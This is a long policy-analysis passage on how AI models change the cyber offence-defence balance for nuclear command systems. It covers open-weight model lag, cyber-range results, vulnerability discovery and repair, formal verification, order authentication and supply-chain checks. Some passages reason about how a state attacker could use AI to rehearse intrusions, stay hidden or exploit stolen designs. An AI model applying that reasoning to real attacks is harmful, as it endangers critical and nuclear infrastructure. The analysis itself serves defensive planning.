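AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model from February 2026. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. A full-length run on the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's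 V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If open-weight models trail it by 4 to 7 months, an equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. With the older delay of 6 to 10 months, it would appear between March and July. The NCSC's Haigh also expects an open-weight equivalent during 2027.

Open-weight models could take longer to catch up with closed models than AISI's measurements suggest. AISI measured the delay against models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that open-weight models may not repeat the jumps in capability those two made. In July 2026, the British institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reported that it was the strongest open-weight model at cyberattack so far, but *UK AISI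 / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the newest closed models.

The states most likely to attack a nuclear command system may not need to wait for the release of a capable open-weight model. The NCSC considers China the best placed to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC told Britain to prepare for such an attack in that period. The forecast concerns power, water and similar services rather than nuclear command systems, and the NCSC expects attackers to exploit old weaknesses on a larger scale. Open-weight models matter more for smaller nuclear powers, which could soon use them to gain most of the software skill for an attack without having the specialists. These states would still lack the spies,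 stolen designs and patience that an operation like Stuxnet needed.

### How far this carries over to nuclear command

The table compares AISI's two simulated companies with nuclear command systems. The last column is based on public descriptions of those systems, and individual components will differ.

| Condition | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | Nuclear command system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Inside the network | Further inside than intended | Outside, often across an air gap |
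| Defenders | None | Automated protection only | Trained staff on duty |
| Equipment | Ordinary office systems | Hardened office systems | Often built to order, some of it decades old |
| Cost of being noticed | None | Almost none | Loss of access, a higher alert level, perhaps war |
| Chances to succeed | 10 attempts | 12 attempts per model | Probably one |

Fast and noisy attacks can work against a company because the thieves have left by the time anyone responds. A state preparing a first strike needs the opposite, access that stays hidden until the day it wants to act. None of AISI's published range results show how well a model can stay hidden from people who are looking for it. (AISI says it is building ranges with active defences.)

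An air gap also removes the network connection to the target that every one of these tests started with. A model can help write code for someone to carry across the gap. Once inside, the code has to work without the model's help unless the attackers can run a capable model on the equipment they have broken into, which is unlikely on something like a 1960s radio receiver.

Equipment unfamiliar to attackers may offer less protection than it used to. The Astra models got through Zero Energy by experimenting on systems whose weaknesses they hadn't been shown. On a live command network, a failed experiment could expose the intruder. But an attacker who obtained a copy of the software or a spare part could let a model experiment on it in private indefinitely. AI therefore makes stolen designs and components more valuable to attackers, and makes it more damaging for a supplier to lose them.

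Twelve successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. To be 95% confident of succeeding at least 99% of the time, an attacker would need about 300 successful rehearsals in a row. At $168 a run, these would cost roughly $50,000, a small sum for a state. The main expense is still an accurate model of the secret system to rehearse on.

The results apply most directly to the ordinary networks around the command system: contractors, parts suppliers, logistics databases and offices. Zero Energy simulates a research company's network, and a firm that designs military electronics may run a similar one. The FBI lists defence and semiconductors among the sectors that attackers have already targeted with AI tools.

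In 2027, any nuclear-armed state can probably get AI capable of breaking into a well-protected office network that nobody is actively monitoring. Running the model would cost a few hundred dollars, though gaining initial access and avoiding detection would add to that cost. No public test has shown a model crossing an air gap, evading a trained security team for months, or cutting a military communications link at a chosen minute.

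## Whether defence can keep pace

The AI models that broke into AISI's simulated companies can also search a defender's software for flaws before an attacker does. Both sides are getting these tools at roughly the same time. Who gains more depends partly on how much each side spends, but more on how fast the defender can repair the flaws it finds.

### What an attack costs and what it is worth

A ratio of costs leaves out what each side stands to gain. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, includes the gains by comparing two differences:

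attacker's benefit − attacker's cost, compared with defender's benefit − defender's cost

Her test case is Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges. She estimates that it cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and that it set back the Iranian programme by less than three months. Intelligence was the main expense, because computers don't generally hold the detailed methods that engineers use to control pressure in a centrifuge, so the attackers needed human spies. But both sides valued Iran's programme at much more than either spent, so the high cost did not prevent the attack.

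Cost would probably do even less to deter an attack on nuclear command. Suppose, with invented numbers, that silencing a rival's forces costs $2 billion and preventing it costs $400 million. The attacker must spend five times as much as the defender, so the balance favours the defender. But a government that expects to lose millions of people in a nuclear war might think $2 billion is cheap. It holds back because the attack might fail and the rival might retaliate. The defender should therefore try to keep the attacker unsure of success as well as make the attack expensive.

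Slayton thinks attackers often look stronger than they are because their goals are simple and many defenders manage their systems badly. She argues that the balance between offence and defence can only be judged for a particular operation between particular adversaries. Skilled labour accounted for most of what Stuxnet cost both attacker and defender. AI makes some of that labour cheaper, such as finding flaws or monitoring a network, but it helps less with work that depends on what nuclear engineers know and never write down.

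### How the balance changes with spending

Some definitions of the offence-defence balance assume that the ratio of attack spending to the defence spending it can overcome is the same at every scale, so if $3 million of attack overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million overcomes $2 million. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border achieves little because an army can go round it, but spending twice as much closes the gap. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap.

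Their software model starts with a program that contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random. The defender finds D of them and fixes them all. The defender has then missed a share (N − D) ÷ N of whatever the attacker found, so on average:

attacker's usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose a system has 10 flaws, and the attacker and defender put equal effort into finding them. If each finds 1 flaw, the attacker ends up with 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds 5, the attacker has 2.5. At 9 the average falls back to 0.9, and at 10 it is zero. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker up to the halfway point and the defender after it, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

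The pattern appears when defenders can block an attack at any point they fully cover, and can eventually cover every point. Missile defence meets the first condition, since an intercepted missile does no damage, but probably not the second. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way or destroy one another. Without such a wall, some missiles always get through. In a simple model that Garfinkel and Dafoe borrow, doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the number of missiles that get through.

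The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders rarely find the same flaws as attackers, so their repairs do little to prevent attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this is true at low levels of effort. They add that with automated tools the two sides may find the same flaws more often, which would help defenders.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, shows that defence depends heavily on whether the defender finds the same weaknesses as the attacker. He imagines a defender who finds a million weaknesses and an attacker who finds only a thousand. If each draws at random from a huge pool, the defender may miss one of the attacker's thousand, and the attacker needs only one. But if the defender's better system finds everything the attacker's system finds, the attacker has nothing left to use.

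### A program with 20 flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the defender fixes everything it finds. An invented example shows how much depends on that. A program has 20 flaws, and both sides put in the same effort, k. The attacker finds each flaw with probability 1 − 0.9^k and the defender with probability 1 − 0.7^k, so at k = 1 the defender is three times as likely to find any given flaw. If the defender fixes a share r of the flaws it finds:

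attacker's usable flaws = 20 × (1 − 0.9^k) × (1 − r × (1 − 0.7^k))

| Effort (k) | Defender fixes all it finds | Fixes 90% | Fixes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 6.0 |

With full repair, the attacker's stock of flaws peaks between k = 2 and k = 3 and then shrinks, but if half the flaws are never repaired, it keeps growing towards 10. With half repaired, the defender has found 94% of all the flaws at k = 8, and the attacker still has six available. Better discovery tools for both sides make this defender worse off, so repair affects the outcome as much as discovery does.

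The example assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find, that the two sides search independently, and that no new flaws appear. It also assumes that repairs work and arrive before the attacker strikes. A real attack may need to exploit several flaws in sequence, which would help the defender.

An average of 0.7 usable flaws still leaves the attacker a 49% chance of having at least one. Reducing that chance to 1% would take an effort of about 21, even if defenders repaired every flaw they found. A nuclear command system therefore also needs protections that work when some of its software is flawed.

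### What automated defenders have managed

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the results, calls it the largest competition so far for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of real open-source code. According to DARPA, the competitors' systems found 54 of them (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). A repair took 45 minutes on average.

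These totals combine the seven finalists, counting a flaw as found if any one of their systems found it, so a defender who runs a single system should expect a lower share. The systems fixed four-fifths of the flaws they found, much better than the "half" column in the table. But the score only covers producing a working patch, which someone still has to install.

Computing and AI use for the whole final cost $359,000. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives an average of about $152 per successful task, such as proving that a flaw exists or patching it.

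The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. They repaired 11 of the 12 in programs written in Java and none of the six in programs written in C, according to CyberScoop. C is older and still common in the software built into equipment, so the C result is probably more relevant to military hardware. However, six flaws are a small sample, and the models behind these systems are now more than a year old.

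### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that maintain important software access to Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, says the partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

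Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of patched flaws. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some had asked the company to slow down. The usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before publication had barely started, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The security technologist Schneier called the numbers "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

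Nearly five months after its launch, Anthropic's Glasswing project had 26,153 findings of all severities. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger but could not reconcile that figure with the 421 shown on the company's dashboard. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

His headline figure, that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of the findings, makes them look slower than they are. About nine-tenths of the findings had never reached a maintainer, because people had to check them first. Maintainers had fixed about 8% of the roughly 2,500 that did reach them, according to the ledger, or about 17% if the dashboard's 421 fixes cover the same findings. Both rates are far below the repair rate in DARPA's competition.

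Some of the flaws were less serious than the model's ratings suggested. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Separate searches had found the same flaws, which is slight evidence for the overlap that helps defenders.

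Reviewers of vulnerability reports are struggling elsewhere too. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that the project behind cURL, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped paying for reports after poor and AI-assisted ones overwhelmed its reviewers. Anthropic has since said it will shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

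Owners who repair their own code can fix flaws faster. Anthropic says its business customers used another model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mainly because they did not have to wait for volunteers. It doesn't say how serious those flaws were or how many the customers left unpatched.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, but many exploit the flaw before the patch is released. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that, on average, attackers now exploit a flaw seven days before its patch comes out. The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

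That average leaves out most flaws, because it covers only those that attackers are known to have used. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published and down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had used 23% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025.

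VulnCheck reports that the median delay between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median that also fell, from 8.5 days to 5. This median is much shorter because it measures the time until a flaw appears on the list of exploited flaws kept by the US agency CISA, so the two figures are not comparable.

None of these figures shows how much of the change AI caused. Garrity said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that the best models have so far been more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Of 1,061 published flaws researchers had discovered with AI, attackers had used only 14.

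That is reassuring about flaws that defenders find and publish, but it is weak evidence about attackers, because the count excludes flaws that spy agencies find with AI and keep secret. A state preparing a first strike would have strong reason to keep the flaws it had found secret until it needed them.

Whether attackers need 5 days or 80 to exploit a flaw hardly matters if an organisation takes a year to install the patch. Lohn says that writing patches has rarely been the main difficulty. Installing them takes much longer, because an update may require switching a system off or break something else. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. AI could therefore help defenders most by testing whether updates are safe to install. If installation stays slow, finding weaknesses faster will only add to the number that organisations know about but haven't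 fixed.

### A dangerous interval, and what could end it

There is a fairly strong case that attackers will have a short-term advantage. Existing software contains years of accumulated flaws, AI finds them faster than people can repair them, and attackers can exploit any that remain unrepaired. Anthropic expects this "interim period" to be risky, though it thinks AI will eventually make software much safer.

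In the long term, developers can search a program for flaws before they release it, when flaws are easy to fix and nobody depends on the old version. They can also prove mathematically that some programs do what their designers specified. Lohn argues that even a superhuman AI could not break such a program directly and would have to attack the assumptions behind the proof, such as the assumption that the hardware works properly.

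Defenders may never gain a long-term advantage if AI also adds new flaws. Lohn expects AI to produce more software, and more complicated software, for defenders to protect. Garfinkel and Dafoe are optimistic about the long term only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. Glasswing suggests that defenders may soon find flaws fast enough, but they can't yet fix them at that speed.

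In his study at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn collected nine existing arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and asked how better AI would change each. He concluded that there is no single answer. Defenders can run large models on their own machines with full access to their own data, whereas an intruder who uses much computing power risks detection. But defenders also have to keep their systems running, and a failed attempt usually does attackers little harm. CSET summarises the result as a possible advantage for defenders that is "far from guaranteed".

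CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more worried about attackers. It gives three reasons:

- The best AI may become too expensive for defenders to run across everything they own, while an attacker can concentrate it on one part.
- AI could run entire attacks at machine speed, which would make them more useful in a war.
- AI still makes mistakes, and attackers who don't mind collateral damage can tolerate them better than defenders can.

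The argument about cost looks weak for nuclear command. Searching code in the final of DARPA's competition cost less than $7,000 per million lines. At a hundred times that price, searching 100 million lines would cost about $66 million, a tiny part of the US system's estimated ten-year cost of $154 billion. The argument about mistakes is also somewhat weaker, because an attacker detected on a nuclear network may provoke the war it hoped to win quickly. The argument about speed is more serious, because the victim has less time to notice an attack being prepared if preparation takes days instead of months.

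CNAS doesn't think the outcome is fixed. It wants governments to measure the balance between attack and defence, fund AI research that helps defenders more than attackers, and make AI companies protect their models from theft. Glasswing is an example of favouring defenders, since it gave them a strong model before the public had it. But the head start helps only defenders who finish their repairs in that time, and AISI's estimates suggest that open-weight models catch up within months.

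### Old equipment with a powerful owner

A government that owns a nuclear command system has advantages that most defenders lack. It decides what connects to what, and it can remove a function it considers too risky. It can make dangerous actions slow or require a person to approve them. It also has the resources to search the same code for flaws again each time a better model appears.

The owner usually holds the source code too, though Matteucci describes some old components whose design documents have been lost. Searching for flaws is much harder for an attacker without the code. Suppose secrecy cuts the attacker's chance of finding each flaw in the 20-flaw program from 10% to 1% per unit of effort. At k = 8, the attacker then holds an average of 0.8 usable flaws instead of 6.0, even if the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds. The protection lasts until somebody steals the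 code, and the owner may not learn of the theft for years.

Repair is where the owner is weak. Changes to certified equipment need new tests, and there are good reasons for them, since a hasty patch could block a genuine launch order or weaken a safeguard against a forged one. The backlog grows with the time that repairs take:

known flaws still open = flaws found per month × months to repair each

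If a team finds one flaw a month and each repair takes 18 months, 18 known flaws are open at any time. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, as several Glasswing partners reported, the number rises to 180, and the list of open flaws becomes a target for theft. A company that finds flaws at the same faster rate but repairs each in two weeks has about five open. The repair times are invented, and the calculation assumes that repairs don't slow down as the queue grows.

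The team still benefits from knowing about these flaws. It can disconnect a vulnerable component, watch it more closely or route important messages around it while the repair goes through certification. These measures count as partial repairs in the 20-flaw example, and they may be the fastest available.

Old equipment meets one condition for a long-term defensive advantage better than most software does, because its code rarely changes. Few new flaws appear, so a patient owner could in principle find and fix nearly all of them. Modernisation removes that benefit by adding a lot of new code that is just as slow to change once certified. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to search new components for flaws as thoroughly as it can before certifying them, while repairs don't yet require a second round of tests.

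### Which targets defenders can hold

The verdicts below combine this evidence with what is publicly known about each kind of target. "Soon" means the next few years.

| Target | Advantage soon | Advantage later | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers and online services whose makers install updates themselves | Defender, narrowly | Defender | Repairs reach users quickly |
| Open-source software run by volunteers | Attacker | Uncertain | Too few people to check and repair findings |
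| Contractors, suppliers and support offices that patch slowly | Attacker | Attacker, unless they patch faster | Known flaws stay open |
| Old, isolated nuclear components | Defender, while their designs stay secret | Attacker, if designs leak and repairs stay slow | Secrecy and physical access |
| New digital nuclear components | Uncertain | Defender, if the owner searches them before certification | Flaws left in at certification |

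The conclusions about nuclear components are the least certain, because nearly all the evidence comes from commercial and open-source software. The conclusion about slow contractors is firmer. It also matters for the old components, because a break-in at a contractor could expose the designs whose secrecy keeps those components safe.

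## Hardening the software, the hardware and the people

The cheapest protection is usually to remove functions, because a removed function needs no patches, proofs or guards. The next step is to isolate what remains. Formal verification comes third because it costs so much per line of code that an owner can afford it only for a small core. A proof cannot stop someone from stealing an authorization code or altering a chip, so orders, parts and people need separate checks.

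### Removing functions, code and connections

New weapons depend on software to perform as intended. Lin's *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which needs at least 8 million lines of software and can carry nuclear bombs in some versions. Each additional line adds to the code that defenders must search, test and recertify after a change.

His remedy is to start with a simple system that does only the minimum nuclear command requires, and to add other functions only once that system works. An entirely independent backup could also perform those minimum functions.

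Hardening a system reduces its functionality, which users rarely accept. Lin observes that functionality wins most disputes with security. The American budget process makes this worse. The military services buy most of the equipment and care mainly about conventional war, while Strategic Command can object to their choices but has little money to fund better ones. Lin would give Strategic Command its own budget.

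Removing a function fails if people restore it informally. If staff can no longer send a file over the network, somebody may carry it across on a portable drive, because security measures that obstruct work tempt people to bypass them. Removal also fails if nobody can do the job without the computer. Lin wants people to keep practising how to do tasks by hand, such as planning bomber refuelling.

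### Isolation and one-way gateways

Even an isolated system has to receive or send some data. Radar data must come in, for example, and maintenance reports may have to go out. A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A common design puts a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. No software can reverse the flow, because the receiving end has nothing to transmit with.

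An outward gateway lets a command post send reports without giving attackers a way in. An inward gateway lets data in but stops an intruder's code from sending anything back, so the attacker doesn't get the progress reports that Lindsay considers important in a sensitive operation. Harmful data can still enter, which makes the parser, the program that first reads incoming data, a likely target. DARPA's *HACMS*, an account of a research programme on secure military software, attributes a significant share of successful attacks to faulty parsers. A small parser that rejects anything in an unexpected format prevents much of this kind of attack, but false radar data in the correct format would still get through.

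The main drawback is that the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to send several copies. If each copy has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing all three of three copies is one in a million. Much commercial software also needs replies and won't work across the gateway. The protection disappears if an engineer adds a second gateway in the opposite direction between the same machines, or leaves a maintenance cable connected that bypasses the gateway.

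### What a proof can guarantee

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification. The proof can cover every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A checker that reads a 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years.

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. seL4's developers proved that its code does exactly what its specification describes, and on some processors they extended the proof to the machine code that runs. They also proved that, in supported configurations that engineers have set up correctly, a program in one compartment cannot read or alter another compartment's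 data without permission, or take over its resources.

seL4's developers report no functional defects in the verified code since they finished the main proof in 2009. They have found defects in the unverified parts. This is their own record, but the code is public and has been in use for over a decade, so outsiders have had plenty of opportunity to contradict it.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11 more, and work on the proof tools took another nine. At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, proofs for the F-35's software would take 8,800 person-years. This is only a rough estimate, but it shows why removal comes first. Speed is a smaller problem, since the verified kernel passed a standard message in 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified rival.

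### The helicopter test

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether such proofs could protect real vehicles. At the start, a red team of professional attackers took control of a small quadcopter in flight and made it ignore its operator. The researchers then rewrote most of its software. They proved that the software was free of a large class of memory errors and would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. After six weeks with the source code and design documents, the red team could not break in by radio.

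The researchers then moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. They ran seL4 on its mission computer, with the critical software in one compartment and an ordinary Linux system for the camera in another. The red team again had six weeks and full knowledge of the design, and failed to break in remotely. The researchers also gave the red team administrator control of the camera compartment. It could run any code there, but could not get out of the compartment or disrupt the flight. DARPA says the red team repeated the attack during a flight with two test pilots aboard, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

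A later demonstration tested two attacks, one by a disloyal maintenance worker who loaded malicious software and one through a camera that arrived already infected. Neither could make the helicopter leave its permitted area, because a verified monitor overrode any attempt. This falls short of full protection against insiders, since keeping the helicopter inside the area doesn't guarantee that it does anything useful there.

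### What the proof left out

A proof about software holds only where its assumptions do, and some descriptions of HACMS claim too much. Defense One's *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof*, a 2025 commentary by two former White House officials, calls the quadcopter's flight software "unbreakable" and argues that a proof holds in conditions nobody has imagined. The first four assumptions below come from seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, and the last two apply to any verified program.

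| Assumption | How it could fail in nuclear command | Other protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware works and nobody has tampered with it | A supplier delivers an altered chip | Inspection of parts |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code and 340 lines of low-level code are correct | A flaw takes effect before the kernel's protections do | Manual review and testing |
| Devices that write directly to memory behave properly | A network card overwrites the kernel | Verified software to control the device |
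| Secrets leak only through channels that the model includes | An intruder infers a secret from how long operations take | Separate machines for the most sensitive data |
| The specification describes what the owner wants | The program faithfully carries out a bad procedure | Outside review and exercises |
| Authorised people act properly | Someone tricks an officer into approving a harmful change | Two-person rules |

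None of the failures in 1979, 1980 and 2010 came mainly from the kind of coding error that a proof rules out, though isolating the training software might have contained the 1979 mistake.

*Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) cites a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods, which include formal verification, could eliminate 80% to 90% of the US military's cyber vulnerabilities. DARPA has promoted these methods for years, so its estimate is probably too high. Even a 90% reduction would leave two flaws in a program that had 20.

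Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying a whole system. They also advise against proving existing code correct when a team could write new code and its proof together. In nuclear command, that favours verifying new components that handle launch orders over verifying software from the 1970s. Adoption elsewhere in the military is at an early stage. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes joint projects of about 24 months with each service. In June 2025, DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* announced that the Air Force had chosen the Reaper drone for its project.

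AI could greatly reduce the work of writing proofs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier attempt had proved 27.06% of a different set. A separate program, the proof checker, accepts or rejects each proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. The model also runs on local machines, so secret code need not be sent to an outside server.

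It had trained on about 200,000 steps from other seL4 proofs, an archive that a new military system would lack. But it also proved 53.88% of the theorems in three other security projects, so at least some of its ability applies beyond seL4. General-purpose models may be less capable at this work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a seL4 theorem that two reasoning models failed to prove even after several rounds of error messages from the checker. People also still have to write the specification, and correct proofs don't fix mistakes in it.

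### Authenticating an order

In the simplest method of cryptographic authentication, the sender and receiver share a secret key, which is a long random number. The sender's equipment combines the order with the key to compute a short tag, and sends both. The receiver repeats the computation and rejects the order if the tags differ. A time or serial number inside the order stops an attacker from recording a genuine one and replaying it later. For a tag of b bits, an attacker without the key can only guess:

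chance of a successful forgery = number of guesses ÷ 2^b

With a 64-bit tag, a trillion guesses have about a one in 18 million chance of success, and a crew would notice the flood of rejected messages long before that.

An attacker can block an order without a key by jamming the radio, cutting the cable or destroying the antenna. The HACMS researchers proved that their quadcopter would act on any genuine message that reached it, but could not prove that messages would get past a jammer. Better cryptography doesn't prevent blocking. Longer tags take longer to send, and a receiver whose key is out of date rejects a genuine order.

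A forger would do better to steal a key, corrupt the machine that checks the tags, or manipulate someone who is entitled to give orders. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) therefore separates checking that an order is genuine from checking whether anyone should have given it. If a president orders a launch by mistake, authentication will correctly show that the order is genuine. Commanders usually welcome checks on authenticity because these protect their control, but they tend to resist checks on their judgement.

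Quantum computers would weaken some of these methods much more than others. The best known quantum attack on a shared key roughly halves its effective length, so finding a 256-bit key would still take about 2^128 steps. Digital signatures let a receiver check a message with a public key, so the receiver holds nothing a thief could use to forge messages. But a large enough quantum computer would break the signatures in common use today.

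The quantum-resistant replacements require sending more data. ML-DSA, a signature method that the American standards agency NIST adopted in 2024, needs at least 2,420 bytes per signature, compared with 64 for a common older type. On a hypothetical radio link that carries 100 bits per second, the old signature would take 5 seconds to send and the new one more than three minutes. That would use over half of the five spare minutes in the earlier launch-on-warning example. Owners of slow links therefore have good reason to keep using shared keys.

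The change is more urgent for software updates, because many devices check an update's signature with a method built into the chip. If such a device stays in service until 2050, the method may become breakable before then, and replacing the method would mean replacing the chip. Designers therefore have to choose the method before manufacture.

### Suppliers, chips and firmware

The federal audit that Lin cites found that the Pentagon sometimes could not fully review a weapon's software because it was denied access to proprietary code. A contract can require the supplier to hand over the source code and everything needed to rebuild the program from it. The owner can then build the firmware (the software stored inside a device) and compare it with what the device contains. Inspectors should read the memory chip directly rather than query the device, because altered firmware could return the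 expected answer.

Examining the circuits inside a chip usually means taking it apart layer by layer, so inspectors can only sample. If an attacker has altered a share p of a large batch and inspectors examine n chips:

chance of finding an altered chip = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the chips are altered, examining a random sample of 50 gives a 39% chance of finding at least one of them, and examining about 300 raises that chance to 95%. If an attacker alters only one chip in a batch of 1,000, a sample of 50 has just a 5% chance of including it.

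The way the military buys chips can make this inspection more effective. If it takes them from general stock and assigns them at random, a supplier can't know which one will end up in a submarine. A saboteur then has to alter many chips to be confident of reaching the right equipment, and sampling catches such widespread tampering. This approach takes time and parts, and strict terms may drive away small suppliers. The inspection also fails if the sabotage is in the original design, because every chip then matches the reference sample. In that case, isolation has to limit the damage, as it did with the infected camera on the helicopter.

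### Two people for every dangerous change

The rule that two people must act together to launch a weapon can also cover changes to software, keys and network settings. The system then accepts a change only with two separate credentials, and nobody can approve their own work.

Suppose one in 1,000 engineers would sabotage the system. If two engineers chosen at random must approve each change, sabotage gets through about one time in a million. But if the second engineer approves 5% of changes without reading them, it gets through about one time in 20,000. The two-person rule therefore depends on the second engineer's attention, which is hard to maintain when nearly every change is harmless.

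Two-person approval fails if both people rely on the same falsified screen, or if a senior officer can pressure a junior one into signing. The second person should examine the change on a different machine and report to a different superior.

Other controls limit what one disloyal person can do. Staff get access only to what their current job requires, and the system keeps records that they cannot edit. Lin goes further and recommends that all operators take the same precautions as if an enemy already controlled their network. He admits that this would be inconvenient and reduce productivity. It could also drive away some of the few people who still understand the oldest equipment.

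### Freezing an old system or updating it

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) carries emergency action messages to bombers and land-based missile crews. Oakes reports in *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home* that the system's core, an IBM Series/1 computer, had run without interruption in the same place for more than 40 years.

The system became famous for its 8-inch floppy disks, which the Air Force replaced with solid-state storage in June 2019 (Insinna, *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*). The officer in charge told reporters, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address" (The Washington Times, 2019). But attackers can reach a computer without using an IP address, as Stuxnet showed.

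The Air Force can't keep SACCS unchanged indefinitely because some of its parts are beyond repair and nobody makes new ones. HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a summary of Air Force budget plans, describes a replacement system still in an early phase called technology maturation, with deliveries planned in stages through fiscal year 2030. The Air Force has begun building a new data centre for it.

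The replacement will move from time-division multiplexing, in which each connection has fixed time slots on a line, to Internet Protocol, in which shared equipment forwards packets by address. Using Internet Protocol doesn't mean connecting the system to the public internet. However, which sites can communicate, now largely determined by the wiring, will depend more on settings that an intruder might change. In return, the Air Force gets equipment it can repair and a centre to monitor the network for intruders.

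The Sentinel missile, which is to replace the Minuteman III in American silos, is a much larger digital project. According to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026), the Air Force and its contractors still had not finalised the software design in February 2026. The first flight had slipped by about four years to March 2028, and the Air Force put the cost at $141 billion or more. The Air Force was restructuring the programme and re-evaluating its requirements, so it could still remove functions before anyone wrote the code for them.

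Because of the delay, Minuteman III may have to stay in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. Air Force officials were confident the missile could last that long but listed the ageing of ground electronics among the unknowns, according to *GAO*, an Arms Control Association article on the auditor's findings.

A longer service life can change whether an update is worth the risk. Suppose a rival has a 0.2% chance each year of exploiting a known flaw in a Minuteman component, and an update has a 3% chance of introducing an equally harmful fault. If the component retires in 2036, the flaw carries a 2% risk over the remaining ten years, so the owner should not update. If it retires in 2050, the risk over 24 years is 4.7%, so the owner should update. These percentages are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, but owners should review a decision to freeze a component whenever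 its retirement date changes.

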